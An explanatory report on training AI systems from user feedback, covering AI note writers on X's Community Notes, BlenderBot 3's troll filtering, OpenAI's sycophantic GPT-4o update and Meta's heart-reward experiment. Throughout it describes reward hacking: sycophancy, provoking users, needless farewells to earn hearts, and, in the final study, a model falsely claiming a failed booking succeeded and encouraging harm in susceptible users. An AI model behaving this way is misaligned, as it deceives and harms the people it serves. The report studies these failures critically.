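AI accounts quickly came to write a large share of Community Notes. In November 2025 the most prolific contributor was an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, as Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. Columbia Journalism Review found early on that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of each day's visible notes. In *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes*, Indicator put the top eight's share at 50.3% in May 2026 and assumed that hobbyists and researchers ran the accounts.

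DiResta reports that six accounts belonging to X's Community Writer supplied 55% of all notes rated helpful in September, and more than 90% of all notes submitted by AI. Twitter had created the programme partly so that the company wouldn't decide what counted as misinformation. Although X now drafts most of the notes that contributors approve, contributors still decide which notes appear.

### Training a writer on the community's ratings

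In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), researchers from X and several universities proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of contributor would rate a draft, rather than pooling everyone's preferences. The system would calculate iₙ from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward for training a language model to write notes that both sides were likely to approve.

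The Community Writer puts much of this idea into practice, although Miller and colleagues don't give the exact reward they used. It works in four steps:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, and the writer skips most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. One of them had extra training on what contributors had previously found helpful.
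3. Other models reject drafts that have weak sources or that contributors seem unlikely to approve. One of these models reads 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures before it decides.
4. After submitting a note, the writer checks its ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints. It deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The extra training alters the model itself, while the 200 recent examples affect only what it reads.

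In four weeks of June 2026, the AI writer drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted 40,000 and got 3,600 approved. It accounted for 52% of helpful notes but received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deleted its unsuccessful notes early. Helpful notes per day from all writers, human and AI, rose by 86% in about a year.

### Are the AI notes any better?

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compared AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. But AI writers choose from lists of posts where users have requested a note, while people can write about any post, so the AI notes may have been on posts where a note was more likely to be displayed.

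Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, got the opposite result with their own AI writer. Community Notes displayed 13.1% of its notes, compared with 18.0% of human notes. Contributors also rejected fewer of its notes as unhelpful, 1.1% compared with 4.1%. The AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers both their display rate and their rejection rate. The human notes in this comparison did twice as well as human notes in general, which suggests that the choice of posts matters at least as much as who writes the notes.

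By October 2026, about 9% of the Community Writer's notes had succeeded, counting those it had deleted. DiResta found this rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific people. X's main advantage is volume, since it can afford tens of thousands of drafts and doesn't have to pay for Grok or for access to X's posts.

DiResta learned about these drawbacks by building an AI program to write notes on election rumours (*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, 2026). Many local government websites block automated visitors, so the program often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeated what an official had already published. Even an accurate, neutrally worded note might not win the raters' approval.

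People and AI partly cover different posts. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by AI. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as people seeing the AI note and feeling no need to write another. Some may have welcomed the help, while others may have given up because the AI usually writes its note first. Before AI writers arrived, the share of writers still active six months after their first note had already fallen from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

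### Learning to please the raters

A model trained on ratings to write notes learns what raters approve of, which may differ from what is true. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking", a form of reward hacking. A model might learn that a calm tone and an official-looking link win approval, and use both for a claim the link doesn't support. Few volunteers will read a 60-page source before rating a note. Cross-party agreement offers little protection, because the same confident sentence can fool people on both sides.

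One of the Community Writer's defences is a model that compares posts containing photos or video with full screenshots of the sources, and rejects a note if the images don't match. But most of the other checks predict whether contributors will like the note, and they could like a note that misleads them. Approval rates can't show whether this problem is growing, since a successful deception would raise them. Somebody would have to check a random sample of approved AI notes against the evidence, as Allen and colleagues did for notes from before the AI writers joined.

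A subtler problem is that the writer can raise its score by avoiding disputed claims. Suppose 100 of an AI writer's notes get plenty of ratings in two weeks, and those rated helpful outnumber those rated unhelpful by ten. Its hit rate is 10%, so it can submit 50 notes a day. If it then adds 25 accurate notes about disputed election claims, and they all get plenty of ratings but no consensus, its hit rate falls to 8% and its limit to 36 notes a day. The Community Writer's first step also skips posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note. Both rules save volunteers' time, but they steer AI writers away from false claims like the one in Los Angeles.

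Li and colleagues expect a similar effect on style. They think a model that only maximises predicted approval would settle on one bland, inoffensive way of writing. They suggest also rewarding it for trying new approaches, and giving raters more help, for instance by having one AI criticise a note and another defend it. This might expose a misquoted source, though raters would still have to decide which AI to believe.

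According to R Street Institute, contributors have so far complained most often that AI notes are unnecessary, and have praised their directness, sources and neutral tone. The praise is reassuring about the notes' quality, but a model learning to game the helpfulness ratings would earn it too.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta began testing its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, as it ended its payments to professional fact-checkers in the US. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested one. Truong and colleagues report that Meta and TikTok both adopted X's core algorithm. Meta tells contributors on its *Community Notes* page that it judges whether people have different views partly by their past ratings.

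Meta's early results resembled X's, with about 6% of notes published. The midterms of November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* that the notes corrected politicians but weren't always fact checks. Outsiders know less about Meta's and TikTok's notes than about X's, because neither company had released its data or code when Truong and colleagues did their study. X publishes its notes, ratings and algorithm, which let researchers find the weaknesses in its formula and the five accounts in Britain.

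## BlenderBot 3: telling helpful users from trolls

Community Notes drops raters who disagree too often with its provisional verdicts. Researchers at Meta tried a similar filter on feedback for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot the company opened to the public in August 2022. They wanted users to help improve it, but after Tay they expected some to try to make it worse. They later released the conversations of everyone who agreed to share them, so outsiders can check how useful the feedback was.

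### LIGHT, a game that learned from its players

The same research group had already retrained agents on what players wrote in LIGHT, a fantasy text adventure. Crowdworkers, people paid by the task online, had helped to write its world of 663 locations and 1,755 characters, according to *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019). *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes the public version, in which a player and an agent each took on a character and spoke six times. A program gave the player stars for replies that suited the character, and a leaderboard ranked the players.

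The agents learned by imitating players, not from players' approval. They chose replies from a list of lines that the team had checked for offensive language, and they learned from players' dialogue which lines suited which situation. This works when players and agents have the same job, because a player who speaks as a knight shows an agent how a knight should talk.

The team trained the first agents on crowdworkers' dialogues, then retrained them twice with players' dialogues added. They tested each version by giving it a conversation and 20 possible replies, one of which was the player's real reply. The first version picked the real reply 81.6% of the time, the second 84.6% and the third 87.6%. By the last version, 13,188 people had played, and the training data included 41,131 of their conversations. Players also liked the retrained agents slightly better. Adding players' dialogues raised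 the share who went on to another conversation by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.7.

Players' messages cost a fifth as much as crowdworkers', since Meta paid only for advertising. Players also used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers and "hug" 3.7 times as often, and they talked less about farms and harvests. An agent trained on their dialogue would learn their preference for action as well as their English.

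Shuster and colleagues also tried removing the conversations with the fewest stars, but accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.7%, and a stricter cut reduced it to 85.4%. The LIGHT results therefore gave them little reason to exclude anyone. But LIGHT's players earned points for staying in character, and its agents could use only lines that the team had checked, whereas BlenderBot 3 gave no points for good behaviour and wrote its own replies.

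### What a thumbs-down asked for

BlenderBot 3 was a large language model that could search the internet and store notes about the user for later in the chat. Meta opened it to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users had to agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose (Meta AI, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

Each of the chatbot's messages had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. People who pressed thumbs-down could say whether the message was off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or bad for some other reason. They could then explain the problem in their own words, and the chatbot tried to recover in its next reply. Users could use a checkbox to keep a conversation out of the data that Meta would share.

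Meta saved the button feedback for periodic retraining, so pressing a button didn't change the model right away. The main experiments used data from the launch to 17 November 2022. The stored notes could affect what the chatbot later told a user, but they didn't change the model.

### Offensive replies in the first week

Within days, the chatbot was claiming that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022). It told CNN Business that it was "alive" and "human" and had an Asian wife (Thorbecke, *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, 2022). When asked about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, it replied that "his company exploits people for money and he doesn't care", according to The Conversation.

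Bloomberg compared these replies to Tay's. They show that Meta's safety measures were inadequate, though Meta's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), had already warned that the chatbot could still make rude or offensive comments. Meta hadn't yet retrained the chatbot on users' conversations, so the replies aren't evidence that users had taught it anything. The Conversation points instead to the hundreds of billions of words of internet text that the model had learned from before the launch. A web search could also have supplied a false claim, or a user could have steered the conversation towards one.

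On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that users had flagged only 0.11% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate. Most people never pressed a feedback button, so many inappropriate messages could have gone unflagged. Xu, Ju and colleagues later paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages for *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). The crowdworkers considered 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged.

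The press coverage may also have changed who used the chatbot and why. Before the launch, Meta had tried it on a small audience recruited through advertisements. Those people were much less hostile and talked less about Meta and divisive politics than the public did later. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to news stories and social media. If they are right, journalists indirectly influenced the training data, because their stories encouraged readers to test the chatbot on the same subjects.

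### Who was a troll?

From the launch to mid-November, the researchers collected 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share. They called a conversation "adversarial" if a safety classifier, a program that detects offensive language, flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this definition, 26% were adversarial.

That percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. An average conversation had 23 messages, so it counted as "standard" with one flagged message (4%) and adversarial with two (9%). With a 1% cut-off, 47% of conversations would have counted as adversarial. Some of the people in those conversations were surely abusive, but others may have been testing the chatbot or discussing a difficult subject, and the classifier's flags can't reliably distinguish them.

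Crowdworkers also judged messages that users had rated. The table shows what share of them the crowdworkers considered good.

| User's reaction to the message | Good, in standard conversations | Good, in adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
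| Thumbs-down: off-topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

A thumbs-down was more informative than a thumbs-up, which added little because most messages were good anyway. Still, crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users called nonsensical. The users weren't necessarily careless, since the person who asked a question is often a better judge of whether the reply answers it than a stranger reading the exchange afterwards.

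The most useful finding is that ratings from people in adversarial conversations were only somewhat less reliable than those from people in standard conversations, even though their messages were far worse. Crowdworkers considered only 45.5% of the adversarial messages good, compared with 75.4% of the standard ones. Many people who insulted the chatbot apparently still gave honest feedback on its replies, so discarding every rude user's ratings would waste a lot of good data.

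### Simulated trolls

With real users, researchers can't know who is lying. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, therefore built a test called SafetyMix, which mixes simulated honest users, or "helpers", with simulated trolls. A model has to learn from their labels which messages are safe and which are toxic. The trolls follow several strategies:

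- call every message safe;
- call every message unsafe;
- approve only of unsafe messages;
- answer at random.

Trolls who call everything safe would teach a chatbot to tolerate abuse, while those who call everything unsafe would teach it to avoid harmless subjects. Trolls who answer at random mostly add noise.

The defences compare each label with what other people's labels would predict. They work roughly like this:

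1. Divide the labels into several parts. Train a model on all but one part and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat until every label has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.
2. Compare each user's label with the prediction.
3. To filter single labels, remove those that disagree with the prediction. To filter users, calculate the share of each person's labels that disagree, and remove everything from people whose share is above a chosen limit.
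4. Train the final model on what remains.

A gentler version gives suspicious feedback less weight instead of removing it. Scoring whole users produces a kind of trust score. If someone has told many lies, their score can help catch another that looks plausible on its own. Ju and colleagues found that user-based methods worked best across various SafetyMix settings, and got similar results on real conversations with a deployed chatbot. The methods also removed many correct labels.

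### Ten labels each from Nora and Omar

Suppose Nora labels ten messages correctly and Omar deliberately mislabels ten others. The model's predictions are right for eight messages in each set.

A filter on single labels removes eight of Omar's labels and two of Nora's, where the model was wrong. Of the ten labels that remain, two are Omar's lies about messages the model had already misjudged, so training on them reinforces its mistakes. A filter on users compares how often each user disagrees with the model, which is 20% of the time for Nora and 80% for Omar. With a limit of 50%, it keeps all ten of Nora's labels and none of Omar's.

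This example assumes that the model is right 80% of the time, but a model trained on the community's labels gets worse as the share of trolls grows. A hypothetical large community illustrates the effect. Everyone labels 20 messages, with helpers always right and trolls always wrong. Each label is compared with the majority verdict of five other people chosen at random, instead of with a trained model's verdict. The filter on users drops anyone who disagrees with the verdicts at least half of the time. The table shows the average share of the remaining labels that would be false.

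| Share of trolls | No filter | Filter on single labels | Filter on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 76% | 98% |

When trolls are a minority, filtering users works much better than filtering single labels. With 40% trolls, it also drops only 7% of the helpers, whereas filtering single labels removes 32% of the helpers' correct labels. But both filters depend on helpers being the majority. If trolls outnumber them, filtering users is the most dangerous method. At 60% trolls, it removes nearly all of the helpers and makes the data far worse than no filter would.

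### Trolls who pass and honest users who fail

Real trolls don't need a majority if they lie selectively. Suppose someone labels 90 messages honestly and lies about 10 that concern one politician. Their disagreement rate is about 10%, well below the limit. If enough others do the same, the model learns the false answer for that politician, and the liars then appear to agree with it on everything. The simulated saboteurs in Community Notes succeeded in much the same way, by shifting the consensus that X's reputation filter judged them against.

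Trolls who approve of everything are also hard to detect when bad messages are rare. Only about 1% of BlenderBot 3's messages were inappropriate, so a person who called every message appropriate would be right about 99% of the time. An honest user who makes occasional mistakes could easily score lower. To catch trolls who approve of everything, a filter would have to score people separately on the messages that are probably inappropriate, and most people would have rated few or none of those.

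The same shortage of ratings affects all scores. About 19% of the conversations contained at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these averaged a little over two ratings each. If a model disagrees with 20% of honest people's ratings, it will disagree with at least one of a person's two ratings 36% of the time. A filter with a limit just below 50% disagreement would therefore drop more than a third of honest people who left two ratings. A higher limit would keep more of them, but also more trolls.

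More seriously, these filters can remove sincere dissenters, as the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested did. Suppose a tenth of users belong to a religious minority and are offended by certain jokes about their religion that most other people consider harmless. One member rates 20 messages, including 12 of these jokes, and disagrees with the model at least 60% of the time, so the filter removes all their ratings. Another member rates the same 12 jokes and 88 ordinary messages and disagrees about 12% of the time, so their ratings still count.

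So the filter most heavily penalizes people who give feedback mainly when something upsets them, which is a natural way to use a thumbs-down button. SafetyMix can't show how often this would happen, because it gives each message one correct label. Ivey and colleagues' method of estimating a separate answer for each group would help, but it needs more information about the raters than BlenderBot 3's buttons collected.

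### How much did filtering help?

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether people would judge a message good or bad, and tried it with different sources of feedback. They tested each version on messages that three crowdworkers had judged unanimously.

| Feedback used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public thumbs | 80.7% |
| Public thumbs, after filtering users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements | 88.8% |
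| Crowdworkers' judgements and filtered public thumbs | 89.2% |

Filtering users removed only about one error in fifteen. Switching to crowdworker judgements helped far more, even though there were only 22,928 of them, compared with 94,428 public ratings. In a separate check, 1,931 crowdworker judgements gave an accuracy of 82.5%, and adding the public ratings raised it to 83.8%. With ten times as many crowdworker judgements, adding the public ratings made almost no difference.

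This comparison favours crowdworkers, since they also supplied the answers in the test. A model trained on users' ratings might do better at predicting what users want, which is arguably more important. Still, the small gain from filtering suggests that either sabotage wasn't the main weakness of the public's feedback or the filter missed much of it. Ordinary disagreement about whether a reply made sense may have been a bigger problem.

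### From feedback to BlenderBot 3x

Imitating users had worked in LIGHT, so the researchers also tried it on a small version of BlenderBot 3. The reward model's average score for its replies fell from 82.9% to 79.0%, probably because many of the users' messages were bad. Crowdworkers considered only 66% of the users' messages good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's.

Training directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't help much either. The best approach was to have a reward model label all of the chatbot's old messages, including unrated ones, and then train on those labels. Training on good messages made the chatbot more likely to use the same words in a similar conversation. For bad messages, the researchers used a method called Cringe loss. At each word of a bad message, it picks another word that the model considered likely, then makes the original word less likely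 relative to that alternative.

For the full-sized model, BlenderBot 3x, they repeated this process three times. They also discarded supposedly good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. This gating reduced the risk that the chatbot would learn to play along with trolls, while it could still learn what to avoid from its bad replies to the same people. But like the keyword filters on Zo, it could also exclude someone who quoted an insult to talk about being bullied.

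Crowdworkers then judged replies in 213 conversations from the public data. They considered 85.3% of the original model's replies good. The share rose to 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. They judged 0.4% of the final model's replies inappropriate, compared with 1.3% of the original's. These are large improvements, but crowdworkers had also helped train the reward model, so the evaluation partly measured whether the chatbot had learned their standards.

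The researchers then ran both models on the public site, which gave a more independent test. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's messages and 2.12% of the old one's. Thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%, but with only 957 conversations in total, that drop could easily be chance. Unlike the crowdworkers, users also called slightly more of the new model's messages nonsensical or repetitive.

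### Safety needed its own training

General feedback did little to make replies safer. The researchers tested small versions of the model on four sets of conversations, from ordinary to very hostile. In the most hostile set, a safety classifier rated 64.2% of the original model's replies as safe. This fell to 59.8% after training on the reward model's labels. The reward model measured many qualities besides safety, such as staying on topic, and some of the messages it scored highly may have been unsafe.

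Showing the model only what it shouldn't say also worked badly, often making it incoherent. So the researchers decided that when a conversation became unsafe, the model should say that the subject seemed sensitive and suggest another. They first trained it to do this with one fixed sentence, but it used that sentence even in harmless conversations, and the reward model's score fell from 90.4% to 39.7%.

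The researchers fixed this by using varied sentences that named the subject and training the model not to use them in safe conversations. The model's score returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of its replies in the most hostile set were safe. The difficult cases came from the public's conversations, but the researchers decided how to handle them instead of counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

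A user who wants to discuss racism or an abusive relationship may need an answer, but this solution changes the subject. The safety classifier would score that change of subject as a success, and the reward model might too.

### When more replies meant worse ones

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the released conversations to test whether implicit feedback could replace ratings. They trained a separate scoring model on each of several signals, such as whether the user replied, whether the reply was long, and whether it sounded joyful. A small version of BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies to each message, and one of the scoring models chose among them.

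Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary chatbot. In the table, a preference of +12 means they preferred the chosen reply 12 percentage points more often than the ordinary chatbot's. A language model judged whether the replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| Signal that the scoring model predicted | Preference over ordinary chatbot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
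| None (ordinary chatbot) | none | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies positively, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Favouring messages that got any reply made the chatbot more controversial without making people prefer it. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking users into answering. This would be reward hacking, since an angry correction counts as a reply as much as a friendly answer does. Facebook had the same problem with angry faces and comments. The chatbot also asked for information more often, in 47.5% of its replies instead of 32.5%.

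Long replies were a better signal and produced the strongest preference, although the chatbot still became somewhat less friendly. The joy signal did nearly as well and halved the share of controversial messages. Some of these differences are small. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% would be an increase from 18 to 25.

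Joy isn't a neutral standard either. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious matters, such as a user's anger about injustice. Someone who has just lost a job is unlikely to answer even an excellent reply with joy. The signal also offers little protection against trolls, who may be delighted when the chatbot says something outrageous.

Implicit signals can also give hostile users extra influence. Adversarial conversations in the BlenderBot 3 data were 14% longer than standard ones, so each one supplies more examples to a scoring model that learns from every message. The users in them also pressed thumbs-up and thumbs-down less often. A system that relied on conversations instead of ratings would therefore give these users more weight, unless its designers capped each person's contribution.

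### After BlenderBot 3x

The public release contained more than 353,000 conversations, about 6.2 million messages and over 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues also provided a version without the conversations in which the user triggered a safety classifier. This version is convenient for researchers who don't want to train on abuse, but it excludes many of the difficult conversations that a safer chatbot has to learn to handle.

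ParlAI, the research framework that hosted the project, lists BlenderBot 3x as the latest in the series. Meta built its next public assistant, Meta AI, on a different family of models, Llama. Early Llama models had done worse in the BlenderBot 3x tests, where crowdworkers considered only 72% to 76% of their replies good. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the Llama models' original training data had less dialogue.

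In 2025, Hillel and colleagues' experiment with one user's votes showed that the danger SafetyMix simulated still existed after BlenderBot. A trust score can limit one user's influence only if the system knows which votes came from the same person, has enough of them to judge, and can compare them against a standard that the attacker hasn't already shifted.

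## ChatGPT and Meta AI: training on thumbs and hearts

OpenAI ran into trouble with user feedback that was probably honest, unlike the false feedback that worried BlenderBot 3's developers. In April 2025, it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Its changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In July, Meta published an experiment in which its assistant, Meta AI, learned to get heart emojis from users, partly by saying goodbye when they weren't ending the conversation.

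### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. During training, several reward signals scored the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. Engineers often tested many small changes to this process separately, then combined them into one update.

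In the April update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, memory of earlier conversations and recent data, and added the reward based on votes. It believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The votes probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Memory increased the flattery in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

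OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have done the damage in combination. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days before, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on a New York Times investigation that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, which was giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. That may well be the main cause, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports the obvious test of training the same update without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared.

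It is also unclear how new this use of votes was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used votes this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its shorter account, OpenAI mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps votes had influenced earlier training less directly.

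### How a small weight can change the winner

Neither account gives the weight of the new reward, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward has a weight of *w*, the totals are:

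candid = 0.8 + 0.5*w*

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer wins when 0.4*w* is greater than 0.2, which means when thumbs count more than half as much as the primary reward.

| Weight of thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | **0.95** | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | **1.23** |

Near the tipping point, a slightly higher weight can change the model's behaviour a lot, because training keeps pushing it towards whichever answer scores higher.

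The example can also show how several changes might pass separate tests but fail together. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.08. Suppose two other changes, one to memory and one to the data, each add 0.05 to the flattering answer's score. The candid answer still leads with any one or two of the three changes, but with all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.02.

### Good figures and an uneasy team

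Before a launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests on a small number of users, comparing their votes, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back every day. Automated tests of HH's behaviour also looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

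The A/B test had little chance of catching the problem, because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. A reply that gets a thumbs-up in training by flattering people will probably get one in the test as well. Cobot's designers had a similar difficulty when they checked its policies against the rewards that had produced them. Measuring return visits doesn't solve the problem either. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI became more likely to think they were right and less willing to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would use it again.

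Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company knew about the unease and launched anyway because the figures were good.

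The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

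Many people objected to a version that the test users had liked. Users may have enjoyed a compliment in a single conversation but found it absurd once they compared screenshots and saw that the model called everyone a genius. Or a minority may have disliked HH from the start but didn't show up in the averages. The people who complained loudest in public weren't a random sample, so their complaints don't show that most users had turned against the update.

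The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from March, known as GG, because an older one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. The last promise matters most, because in April the company had enough warning but launched the update anyway because the figures looked good.

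### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's researchers published the weights that OpenAI left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that Meta AI users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. This report counts hearts as explicit feedback because people send them on purpose, though the paper calls them implicit. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. This link was slightly stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up votes.

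Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Each example contained a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the user had sent a heart. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the label. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live A/B tests.

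This method treats the lack of a heart as a negative label, so a user who was delighted with a reply but never sends hearts gives it the same label as a user who hated it. The result depends heavily on people who like sending hearts and on when they send them, such as during personal writing and conversations where they bond with the AI.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant, which differed only in the weight of the Love reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly chosen users.

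| Version | Weight of Love | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. Per million replies, the aggressive version earned only 280 extra hearts and, at the rates in the table, wrote "bye" in almost 21,000 more replies. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a margin of error that runs from under 1% to almost 19%. That range assumes that every prompt is independent, but one enthusiastic user may send many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

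The farewells came from the training data, where replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. People often sent a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, but the model learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant conversation first, which is a clear case of reward hacking. The aggressive version sometimes ended chats for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. XiaoIce's designers had worried that a chatbot would drag out conversations to raise its score, whereas this reward encouraged a chatbot to cut them short.

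Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. It didn't repeat its farewells in the same way, though its use of "bye" nearly tripled. They also suggested replacing the weighted sum with a rule that gives a reply credit for hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. Under a weighted sum, a high score for hearts can make up for a low helpfulness score, so a needless goodbye can still be rewarded. The rule would prevent that, but they left testing it to future work.

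The reward model trained on hearts also penalised some justified refusals, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering out these examples barely helped, so the researchers kept them, along with hostile users' feedback, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, whereas the makers of a coding assistant can at least check whether a user kept the suggested code.

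The assistant's tone became bubblier, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Users who wanted these may have been happier, but everyone in a test group got the same model, including people who wanted help with a tax form and had no use for a bubbly tone.

### When the average hides harm to a few

A model trained on everybody's votes can also learn to treat people differently, because its replies can depend on what they write about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to exploit susceptible users. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected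 new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

The conversations covered four situations:

- a user in a therapy-like chat wanted support for a harmful habit;
- a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed;
- a user was unsure whether to try something harmful;
- a user asked a politically loaded question.

When all the simulated users gave ratings that the model could exploit, it started behaving badly within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, users couldn't see the error themselves and gave worse ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

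The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by reducing the share of susceptible users, in one case to 2%. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't identify who was gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

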